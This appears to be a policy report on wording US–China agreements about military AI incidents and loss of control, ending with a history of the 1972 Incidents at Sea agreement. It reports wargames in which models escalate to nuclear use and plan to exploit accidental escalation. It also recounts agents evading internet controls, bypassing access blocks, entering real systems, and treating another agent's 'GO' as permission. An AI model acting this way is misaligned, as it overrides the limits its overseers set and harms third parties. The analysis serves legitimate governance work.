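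Neither government could have found this problem by testing only its own boats, because it comes from the combination of two sets of rules. Comparing the rules beforehand would reveal each side's rules to the other. If every shot fired under standing orders counted as a decision by the government that owns the boat, neither side could disown its boats, but taken literally, this would also turn the accident into two deliberate attacks. Each government would do better to accept responsibility for the damage its boats had done without conceding or alleging that anyone had chosen to attack.

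| Event | Nobody ordered it | Outside the commander's intent | A person approved it on false AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with orders only to watch opens fire | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Drone fires on a drifting boat under a standing order | Disputed | Covered, if the owner is honest | Not covered |
| US forces board the Chinese ship | Not covered | Only on a stretched reading | Covered |
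| Two swarms provoke each other under standing orders | Disputed | Covered, if both owners are honest | Not covered |

### Escalation in simulations

Researchers have had language models play out crises to study how AI systems behave in them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games at King's College London with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers, loosely based on the Cold War. On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

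Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes whose aftermath Payne could observe.

Payne's simulation also included something close to unsanctioned escalation. It had a small probability of replacing a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action or technical failure. The side that suffered the accident knew about it, but its opponent saw only the action. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, but that figure depends on the probability Payne chose and is not evidence of how often real systems fail.

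The models' comments on the accidents are more useful. After one, GPT-5.2 wrote that it "provides a 'madman' window", because the opponent might now expect GPT-5.2 to escalate unpredictably. Gemini likewise wrote that it would use the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given it. A government could make the same calculation and prefer not to explain a malfunction that had frightened its rival into retreating.

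Two of the accidents ended in all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had selected a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation raised both choices to the top of the scale. In the second game, GPT-5.2 had already authorised a nuclear campaign, so only the escalation beyond it was unsanctioned. Accidents and choices are easily confused, even in Payne's own write-up. In the main text, Payne attributes the final step in both games to the accident mechanism, but in footnotes about the same games he writes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war. A rival government without the logs would find it even harder to tell an accident from a choice.

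Time pressure seemed to make escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other scenario details. Armed forces still have reason to test a model under several kinds of pressure before relying on it, because a model that behaves well in an open-ended exercise may not do so as a deadline approaches.

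Earlier studies had similar findings. According to Payne, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, and that the models' choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario.

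An AI adviser could make a crisis worse through restraint as well as aggression. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared AI and human decision-making in a simulated conflict over the Taiwan Strait. The human team declined to use force to defend Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of Taiwanese-held islands near the Chinese coast, but it sent ships to run China's blockade and warned that it considered an attack on a US satellite an act of war. The team playing China was more willing to act aggressively against the AI-led side, apparently because that side seemed to want to minimise confrontation. The China team's players were American, and the institute cautions that they may have projected their own thinking onto China.

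We can't estimate from this evidence how likely a fielded system is to escalate. Payne's percentages come from small samples. Each model had 14 chances to start a nuclear war, counting both sides of its game against itself, so GPT-5.2's 14% rate represents two cases, both accidents. The models played heads of state with nobody to overrule them, and their menu of actions included nuclear strikes on every turn. A patrol drone runs different software and has no such menu. The simulations are closer to military decision support, where a model that never suggests a concession could narrow the choices a leader considers. Even there, they mainly test which action a model selects, whereas the chatbot in the ship episode got a fact wrong. A model that avoids nuclear escalation in a simulation could make the same mistake.

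### Which danger is greater

People who worry about military AI disagree about whether to fear AI that acts on its own more than AI that misleads the people in charge. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that public debate has focused on rogue AI and neglected the near-boarding, in which a language model almost misled the United States "under direct human supervision". OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. Many observers see these incidents as a warning that AI systems may come to pursue harmful aims of their own. Biddle instead compares them to a weapons test in which people launch a guided missile and it veers off course.

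There is good evidence that misleading output is already a problem. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models at all classification levels. Yet several officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, as reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Outside the government, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has also warned about the reliability of these tools in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking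 it, according to PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026).

The main argument for worrying more about autonomous action is that it leaves people less time to catch mistakes. Officials could save the ship operation because there was time to check the intelligence report before the boarding. The two swarms would leave no time to check. Biddle also goes too far in suggesting that the episode could have led to human extinction, since people would have had to make several more decisions before a boarding led to a nuclear exchange. On the present evidence, misleading output is more likely to cause the next US–China incident, but autonomous weapons could make an incident harder to stop once it has begun.

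Those most concerned about autonomy would put on a shared list a weapon that fires without a person's decision and a system that keeps operating after an order to stop. Those most concerned about distorted judgement would add military action based on an AI conclusion that nobody has checked. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that preventing catastrophe requires the old intelligence discipline of checking information against several sources. In the same article, Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, said that cooperation does not require sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data.

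Shen's point holds more easily for the drone than for the intelligence report. A foreign navy can see that a drone has fired. The Americans could prove they had checked a report properly only by showing China their sources, which in this case included signals intelligence. A formal explanation of the ship episode might therefore have revealed which communications the United States intercepts. Negotiators looking for easy agreement would probably list the drone and leave out the intelligence report, even though the report nearly caused a clash. The report belongs on the list, but it needs wording that doesn't depend on how anyone checked it.

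### A clause worded by outcome

A clause for both failures, and for the swarms, might read as follows. The italics mark the words that still touch doctrine or intelligence.

> While the parties are at peace, no weapon or craft of one party may fire on, ram or board another party's crewed vessel unless *a person has decided on that act at the time*. If the parties' uncrewed craft fire on each other, each party will order its own to stop, and neither will treat the exchange as *a decision to attack* before *the other has had time to reply*. A party that boards or attacks another's vessel and does not find *the grounds it gave* will acknowledge a failure, whatever caused the mistake.

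Both sides can observe firing, ramming and boarding. The clause refers to "a person" without specifying a rank, so neither navy has to reveal which officers may approve a shot. This wording also means that a lieutenant who fires without permission doesn't breach the clause but commits a failure of discipline, a problem navies had to deal with long before AI.

The words "decided on that act at the time" matter most in the clause and touch doctrine most directly, because they rule out pre-delegated fire on crewed vessels. A state that objected to them would suggest that it plans to let its drones hold the strait against warships after losing radio contact. Outsiders also can't confirm that a person made the decision. The words are probably worth keeping despite these drawbacks, because without them the clause would permit the shot at the drifting fishing boat.

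In the part about uncrewed craft, "a decision to attack" refers to the other side's intentions, which neither party can see. "Time to reply" is deliberately vague because a figure in minutes, though useful in a crisis, could help each side estimate how quickly the other's commanders can learn of an incident and respond.

The phrase "the grounds it gave" would require a boarding party to state what it suspects, but not how it knows or whether a chatbot was involved. If the Americans had announced that they were looking for nuclear components and found none, they would have had to acknowledge a failure, and China wouldn't have needed to learn anything about the analyst's software. Governments may resist this wording because it also covers ordinary human mistakes, and a guilty crew could defeat it by throwing the cargo overboard. The wording wouldn't have applied to the events of spring 2026,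 because the Americans stopped before anyone boarded the ship.

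## Self-exfiltration and other losses of control

Rivals might also want to rule out *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies its own weights out of the environment its developer controls, without permission. *Loss of control* is broader and means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Self-exfiltration can lead to loss of control because the developer can't switch off machines that belong to someone else.

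The definition of self-exfiltration covers only the movement of a model's own weights, so it excludes cases where a model leaks a password or plants a program on someone else's server. It also requires that the weights move without permission, because a company may well use software agents to move its models between data centres.

"The environment its developer controls" is less clear. Developers rent many of their computers, so control can't mean ownership. A model might also start a hidden copy of itself on its developer's own machines. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), advises developers to restrict channels for copying weights and for "unmonitored model inference", which means running a model with nobody watching. If self-exfiltration required the weights to leave the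 company's computers, a hidden copy wouldn't count, although people might have no more control over it than over a copy abroad. A better test is whether the developer can find the copy and stop it.

### Four events that resemble it

Self-exfiltration is different from a model acting outside its test environment while its weights stay put, though people often confuse the two. In the second case, the model runs on its developer's machines and sends commands to computers elsewhere, so the developer can end the episode by stopping the run. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic said that Claude did not exfiltrate itself or deliberately try to escape in any of these cases.

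Self-replication means that a system makes working copies of itself, with or without permission. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available AI models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. The models' developers had already published the weights, so no self-exfiltration took place. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, while the leading American ones mostly keep theirs secret. If the United States and China agreed on a red line against models escaping a developer's control, it would therefore apply mainly to American models.

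In a theft of weights, a person decides to take them, but the owner may have trouble telling theft from escape because a thief could trick a model into sending out its own weights. Under the US agencies' definitions, an action that an adversary directed, for example through instructions hidden in text that the model reads, counts as instructed and not as the model's own failure. That distinction is reasonable for a company investigating an incident, but a government that used it with a rival would have to say whether it had found an intruder, and the most likely intruder would be that rival.

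An AI system can resist shutdown without copying itself to other hardware. For example, a model might disable its own stop command, or a patrol drone might ignore an order to return. A model that has copied itself abroad might still stop immediately if someone could reach it with a stop command.

### The wordings already in use

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a set of red lines at an International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing. One was that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and assistance. This covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which prominent scientists and former politicians launched in September 2025, gave self-replication as an example of a possible red line and likewise said that AI systems should not be capable of it.

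The word "able" turns the scientists' red line into a limit on capability. A government could prove that it complied only by showing what its best models can do, which is among the things it most wants to hide. A rule that "no AI system may copy itself without approval" would be easier to sign because it bans an event. But the scientists had a good reason to go further, since a ban on the event does nothing until a model has already escaped. A developer can reasonably adopt the stricter rule and test its models in private, but two rival governments would have trouble agreeing to it without sharing their tests.

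Legal definitions are mostly narrower, because they determine what a company has to report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Companies that follow the code also have to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the "(self-)exfiltration" of weights. The brackets let a company report that weights have left without first establishing whether a thief or the model took them. The same wording would let a government acknowledge that weights had got out without disclosing what it knew about foreign spies.

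California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold. It counts exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of a model, as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model copying itself to a foreign server wouldn't qualify on its own, but it could if the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can easily recognise injury, but a rule that depends on it applies too late to help anyone contain an escaped model.

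New York's RAISE Act, as Matias and Zhang explain, identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that such thresholds can't account for AI agents, and that autonomy, access to tools and the place of use would measure risk better. In a treaty, the threshold each side proposed would also reveal something about its training runs, as the proposed yield limits did in the test-ban talks.

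China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, is closer in substance to the scientists' red lines. The first version's list of possible future dangers included AI that acquires outside resources, replicates itself and seeks power over people. It described these risks but included no test for deciding whether a particular event had crossed a line, so Chinese and American officials could agree on the entire text and still disagree about the first real case.

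The three US agencies give the most detailed wording. They define a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these, explicitly or implicitly, to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. An incident counts whether or not it harms anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The definitions are voluntary for companies but specific enough to test on real events.

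### The incidents of 2026

None of the main incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 was self-exfiltration. Whether they meet the other definitions often depends on a single word.

| Incident | Self-exfiltration | Control incident (US agencies) | Critical safety incident (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | No | Yes | Only if the models deceived OpenAI |
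| Claude models attack real organisations, having been told they were in a simulation | No | Disputed: "uninstructed" | Unlikely |
| OpenAI agent enters non-public parts of a Medicare service | No | Disputed: "operator" | No |
| Claude files 20 visa applications | No | Disputed: "significant" | No |

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in August. OpenAI had been testing its models' ability to attack software. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and communicated through unapproved channels. They then entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own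 research clusters. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible.

The break-in does not count as self-exfiltration, because that requires a model to copy out its weights and OpenAI did not report that any had. It does fit the US definition of a control incident, which requires the action to be "uninstructed". One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as though it had received permission. Under the US definition, an instruction has to come from the operator or an adversary, and the second agent, which was also OpenAI's, was neither. If an outside attacker had posted the message, the same action would have counted as instructed.

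It is less clear whether OpenAI lost control of its models. The company called the episode a "warning shot" showing that loss-of-control incidents are now possible, which stops short of calling it one. After a security alert on 19 July, staff began stopping the runs, and they later deactivated and encrypted the research model, so people were able to stop it. But agents had been getting unauthorised internet access since late May. One internal team had noticed some of this, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what was going on. Even so, the term "loss of control" is more useful if it refers to cases where people try to stop a system and fail, because otherwise it would cover every fault that goes unnoticed for a week.

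Anthropic's incidents were different because the company had unintentionally misled its models. It told them to break into a simulated network and said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models attacked real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic argues that this was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models were doing what the test asked, which would make the attacks at least partly instructed.

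However, the models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real system, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Deciding whether an attack was "uninstructed" might require reading that reasoning, which a foreign government couldn't do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January 2026, that the company had missed in its first search. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A rival couldn't check that result without access to the transcripts.

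Another case shows why "escaping a test environment" is too narrow a description. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its tests, so the model didn't have to break out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) nevertheless reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took "unsanctioned actions", meaning actions beyond the intended scope of the test, that affected real people and organisations. OpenAI likewise reported that its GPT‑5.6 Sol had been involved in two events in which models exceeded the scope of an institute test. "Unsanctioned" means something different here than in "unsanctioned escalation", so an agreement that used the word in both senses would need to define it twice.

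In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page. The Australian government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*), while OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names (Novaknown, 2026, *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident a "hack" and said the agent had also written files to an internal server, which OpenAI did not confirm in its published account. The government and OpenAI both said there was no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

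The US definition concerns limits that the agent's operator imposed, but in this case the Australian government imposed the blocks. The event therefore counts only if OpenAI had at least implicitly required its agent to respect other people's access controls. OpenAI would presumably say that it had, but an agreement between states shouldn't depend on the policy of the company whose agent broke in. The affected country cares about whether the agent bypassed that country's own blocks.

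The visa applications were the least harmful incident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have", without naming the website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised.

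Hoefer thinks this looks a lot like a control incident, since nobody had told the model to use the real site. But the action also has to be "significant", and Anthropic said the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. Twenty forms full of blanks are a nuisance to a visa office. A similar error that sent twenty false warnings to a missile-defence centre would have had far graver consequences. Whoever applies the definition has to judge what counts as significant, which is tolerable within one country but would invite argument between two.

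### Whether both governments fear the same thing

A government has its own reasons to prevent these failures. OpenAI's agents disabled one of the company's internal services before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company said this work came at "significant cost". Escaped models could do much more damage.

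But the rival might also gain from an escape. Suppose an American model copied its weights to a server in Shenzhen and Chinese engineers found them. China might suffer the first break-ins, but it would obtain a model that its spies might otherwise have spent years trying to steal. The Americans would have a reason to say nothing, because a warning would tell China what to look for. Both governments would want to prevent the escape, but their interests would diverge once it happened.

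Chinese officials have expressed concern about loss of control over AI. Karson and Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that President Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and has recently singled out "technological loss of control". China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan put AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

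Karson and Koh, of the think tank IAPS, see signs that Chinese and American views of the risk are converging. The emergency plan is better evidence of this than a diplomatic speech would be, because China wrote it for its own officials, who have to prepare for the emergencies it names. The Qiushi essay also had a domestic audience. Still, neither document commits China to telling anyone else about an escape.

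The two governments may also mean different things by "loss of control". An American engineer usually means that a developer can't control its model. A Chinese official might mean that too, but "technological loss of control" could equally refer to a technology that the state no longer controls. A model that faithfully helped a group of dissidents would be out of control in the second sense but not the first. A shared definition should therefore specify who has lost control of what, because otherwise one side could unknowingly promise to treat political opposition as a technical failure.

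### Software that a state wants to spread

States find it hardest to agree on a definition when one of them wants some of its software to copy itself. In 2017, a self-spreading program called NotPetya caused havoc in Ukraine and then in companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military, yet the program also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. A state might want an AI version for wartime that moves through an enemy's networks and adapts without instructions from home. The same state would be alarmed if the program spread to the wrong country or ignored an order to stop.

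A state that plans to copy AI systems onto other parties' computers could sincerely support a ban on unsanctioned copying but not a ban on all copying. If the draft read "No AI system may copy itself onto another party's computers", the state would want to add "unless a government has authorised it". Asking for that exception would suggest that it has such a programme. Suppose the rival initially puts the chance of this at 20%, and that 60% of states with a programme would ask for the exception, compared with 10% of states without one. Out of 100 states, 12 of the 20 with a programme would ask, and so would 8 of the 80 without one. The request would therefore raise the rival's estimate from 20% to 60%.

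Negotiators could avoid this by putting "without authorisation" in the draft from the start, so that nobody has to ask for it. But the phrase causes a problem if a copy of one state's AI system turns up in a rival's electricity grid. Saying that it authorised the copy would mean admitting to an attack, so the owner will say that the copy escaped or deny that the software is its own, and the rival will have no way to check.

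A narrower ban could list places where no self-copying system may go, such as hospitals or nuclear command networks. The victim could easily tell if a copy appeared in one. But a state that asked to remove electricity grids from the list would reveal that it planned to use such a system against them. The parties could instead promise to stop any of their self-copying systems when the other side asks. That would limit the damage, but a state that had secretly released one might prefer to let it run, because stopping it on request would prove that the state owned it.

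Karson and Koh would set most of this aside. They propose a channel for shared risks such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and loss of control, and would leave clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state to other mechanisms. Governments would not have to discuss their cyber weapons, but they would still have to decide which kind of incident they faced. Karson and Koh also define an AI incident as one that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The Medicare and visa cases would fall well short of that definition, and a model that copied itself abroad and lay dormant might too.

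### A clause and its weakest word

No public account of the 2026 incidents describes a model copying out its weights, but models repeatedly entered systems that nobody had told them to enter. A ban on self-exfiltration alone would leave out the failure that occurs. Governments will find unauthorised entry harder to discuss than self-exfiltration, because it is also part of their intelligence agencies' work. The following clause might cover both, with the words that touch on secrets in italics.

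> No AI model may copy its weights to a computer, run itself there, or enter computer systems in another party's territory unless *a person responsible for it* has *approved*. If a model does any of these things without approval, or continues after such a person has told it to stop, the party *responsible for the model* will acknowledge a failure once it knows, even if the model was being tested and no one was harmed. A party that finds the other's escaped model will not use it.

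If the Medicare service had been Chinese, this clause would have covered the agent that entered it, without any dispute over whose access blocks counted. It would not have covered the visa applications, because filling in a form on a public website isn't entering a system. The clause requires authorisation from "a person", so one agent can't authorise another, as one did in the Hugging Face break-in. The phrase "responsible for it" is broad enough to include someone who runs a model with public weights, though outsiders may struggle to identify that person. The promise not to use an escaped model is almost impossible to check, but it might make an owner slightly more willing to disclose an escape, particularly if using the model would be hard to keep secret for long.

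"Approved" is the weakest word, because the evidence of approval is in the owner's records, and a government could invent or deny it when convenient. The scope of approval is also uncertain. Someone who tells an agent to find some spending figures has approved a search, but might not have considered what the agent should do if it is denied access. A state that releases a self-spreading program may approve it once and let it make ten thousand copies, which is another case of pre-delegation.

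Negotiators could require approval for every copy, but a state that wanted to release a self-spreading program would resist the change and reveal its plan. They would probably do better to leave "approved" as it is and accept that the clause covers only accidents. The clause would then permit a self-spreading program that a state had released on purpose, until the program failed to stop when the state told it to.

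## The Incidents at Sea agreement and its successors

Rival navies have already agreed on how to avoid accidents, and they did so without describing their weapons to each other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which sets rules for how their ships and aircraft behave when they meet. It is the best-known example of a *conduct rule*, a rule about visible behaviour that does not limit what a party may own.

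### Collisions and mock attacks

For two decades after the Second World War, confrontations between American and Soviet warships happened mostly near the Soviet coast. They spread in the mid-1960s, when the Soviet navy began to operate on every ocean. The historian David Winkler describes them in a paper in *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), the Naval History and Heritage Command's record of a conference on the two navies. Soviet ships aimed weapons at American carrier groups, fired flares, blinded crews with searchlights and manoeuvred dangerously around ships that were launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Soviet officials complained in turn about American jets that flew low over their ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the US Navy in the early 1970s, admitted that "it took two to play the game."

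On 10 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer and the USS Walker collided in the Sea of Japan, and another Soviet destroyer hit the Walker the next day. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, proposed that Washington consider letting the navy open fire in such cases. President Johnson's government instead proposed talks in April 1968. Moscow didn't accept until November 1970.

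Winkler considers several explanations for the change of mind. A Soviet destroyer had collided with the British carrier Ark Royal the evening before, and Soviet sailors had died, but he doubts that a bureaucracy could have reacted so fast. He thinks the Soviet navy wanted the prestige of dealing with the U.S. Navy as an equal. It also had a vulnerable merchant fleet to protect, and it didn't entirely trust its own captains.

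Robert Congdon, an American delegate, recalled two decades later that a Soviet officer had spoken to him at a reception in Leningrad during the first round of talks in October 1971. The officer said that the Soviet navy had given its new missile cruisers to men in their early thirties, and that some of them might lack the maturity or skill to handle the ships. If Congdon remembered correctly, the talks exposed a Soviet weakness, which may have helped. The admission was embarrassing enough to be believable, so it gave the Americans a reason to think that the Soviets really wanted rules.

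### The ten articles

John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, head of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's visit. According to Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs negotiated it in only two sessions of nine days each.

Article 1 defines the ships and aircraft that the rules cover. A warship must have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline, and an aircraft must be "manned", so the definitions, read literally, exclude patrol drones.

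Article 2 requires commanders to observe "the letter and spirit" of the international collision regulations (quoted in Ross 2015). Those regulations already specified when a ship must give way, so the two governments did not have to write new traffic rules.

Article 3 covers situations the collision regulations did not foresee, such as one warship following another for days to watch it. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists lists the main duties. Ships that are spying on others must keep a safe distance, avoid "embarrassing or endangering" them, and stay out of the other side's formations. No ship may simulate an attack by aiming its guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and none may launch objects towards them or light up their bridges. A sailor on the other ship can see all of these acts, and whether they break the rules doesn't depend on whether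 the gun was loaded, what its range is, or what the captain intended.

Article 4 requires aircraft commanders to use the greatest caution and prudence in approaching the other side's ships and aircraft, and bans mock attacks and aerobatics over ships. Article 5 requires carriers to signal before they launch or land aircraft. In 1974 the navies added a special code for such messages, so a captain can announce a turn without explaining the mission. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) explains to American crews that a ship begins with a signal meaning that a local code follows, and identifies itself on the radio only as "U.S. warship" or "Russian warship".

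Article 6 requires each side to warn, as a rule three to five days ahead, of any activity that might endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile exercise. The warning identifies the area to avoid but need not describe the missile. Under Article 7 the governments exchange information on incidents through their naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals. Under Article 8 the agreement renews automatically unless a party withdraws, and Article 9 provides for a yearly meeting to review how it is working. The last article set up a committee to study whether fixed distances between ships and aircraft would be practical. In 1973, after the first review, a protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to merchant ships and other non-military vessels.

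The Navy's instructions also describe how a complaint works. A ship reports an incident by message so that the Americans can raise it with the Russian attaché soon afterwards. These conversations are not diplomatic protests, and the instructions tell officers not to call them that. A detailed report follows within 15 working days, for use at the yearly review. The Navy considers video the most convincing evidence, especially if it shows part of the filming ship to give a sense of distance. Close-ups taken for intelligence have limited value. The details of an incident normally do not need to be secret. For example, the Americans can prove that a gun swung towards a ship without revealing what else they know about the ship that carried the gun.

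### What the negotiators left out

The Soviet Union wanted fixed minimum distances, which became the main point of disagreement. Winkler reports that the United States refused because it feared setting a precedent for negotiations on the law of the sea and because fixed distances would have hindered its spying. American warships made hundreds of visits to foreign ports, where they welcomed visitors on board, but Soviet ships were much harder to see up close except at sea. The same limit would therefore have hindered American spying more than Soviet spying.

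The refusal protected a method of collecting secrets. It revealed little, because Soviet captains could see how close the Americans came and were already almost certain of the method. But it left a "safe" distance a matter of opinion, and the inexperienced captains who most needed a number didn't get one. The Soviets proposed a fixed distance again at later reviews, without success. Some American participants told Winkler that the proposal had probably been benign.

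The agreement contains almost no rules for submerged submarines, and this omission protected a more important secret. It covers submarines only on the surface, although ships exercising with submerged ones must show a warning signal. Smith writes that the United States insisted on leaving out rules for submarines that meet each other. A submarine is useful because rivals don't know where it is. To complain that a rival's submarine had come too close, a navy would have to admit that it could detect the rival and that it had a submarine of its own in the area.

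With no rule to keep submerged submarines apart, the USS Baton Rouge collided with a Russian submarine in the Barents Sea in February 1992, and the USS Grayling hit another there in March 1993. But a rule probably wouldn't have prevented either collision, since a crew can't keep its distance from a submarine it can't locate.

Aircraft were harder to agree on, and American officials decided what they wanted to protect before negotiating about them. Warner's instructions for the first round didn't allow him to negotiate about encounters between aircraft, so the Soviets agreed to postpone the matter. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a member of the National Security Council staff, then wrote to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, recommending a study to make sure that the American position "would adequately protect our operational and intelligence interests" (Sonnenfeldt, 1971, *NSSM on US-Soviet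 Incidents at Sea Talks*). A week later, Kissinger told the military, the diplomats and the CIA to estimate what the Soviets would ask for and to prepare alternative American positions (Kissinger, 1971, *National Security Study Memorandum 140*). The result was the phrase "caution and prudence", which sets no numerical limit and leaves each pilot to decide what it means.

The agreement also does not cover territorial waters. The two sides left them out because they disagreed about the law, not to protect secrets, but the gap left room for the best-known clash of the period. In February 1988, two American warships sailed through part of the Black Sea that Moscow regarded as its own, to test the Soviet claim, and two Soviet warships rammed them. Because both sides acted deliberately, a better rule against accidents would not have helped until they agreed on who was allowed to be there.

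### How much the agreement achieved

Winkler (2016) writes in *Trust Began with a Lie* that incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade. In 1985 John Lehman, the Secretary of the Navy, said they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. That year the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success for arms control" in an article. Neither Winkler's account nor Lehman's remark includes a count, so the size of the fall is uncertain. A review of Winkler's book, the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, notes that he lists more than 300 reportable incidents between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. That would be about seven a year through 2016.

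When the agreement was signed in 1972, relations between the superpowers were improving, and the Soviet navy had its own reasons to restrain its captains. One would therefore expect incidents to fall over the next few years even if the agreement had no effect.

The early 1980s are a better test of the agreement because relations were terrible. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the Americans complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules six times in about a week around the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents that month, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). A Pentagon lawyer pointed out that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and the delegation went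 to Moscow, though it declined the more lavish entertainment. The Soviet officers were offended and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

After the 1983 review, Lehman told reporters that when the Americans had complained of a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped." After Soviet complaints, the Americans had also changed how their fighters flew alongside Soviet bombers. That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships harassed the Americans and Japanese searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested under the agreement, and the harassment ended.

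These episodes are much better evidence than the overall trend, because in each one a particular behaviour changed soon after a particular complaint. The accounts come mainly from American officers who were proud of the agreement, and a Soviet account might have credited something else. But improving relations can't explain restraint in 1983. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, concludes that the channel between the two navies changed their behaviour more successfully than ordinary diplomacy did. The agreement probably ended some dangerous habits, but how much it contributed to the fall in incidents during the 1970s is unknown.

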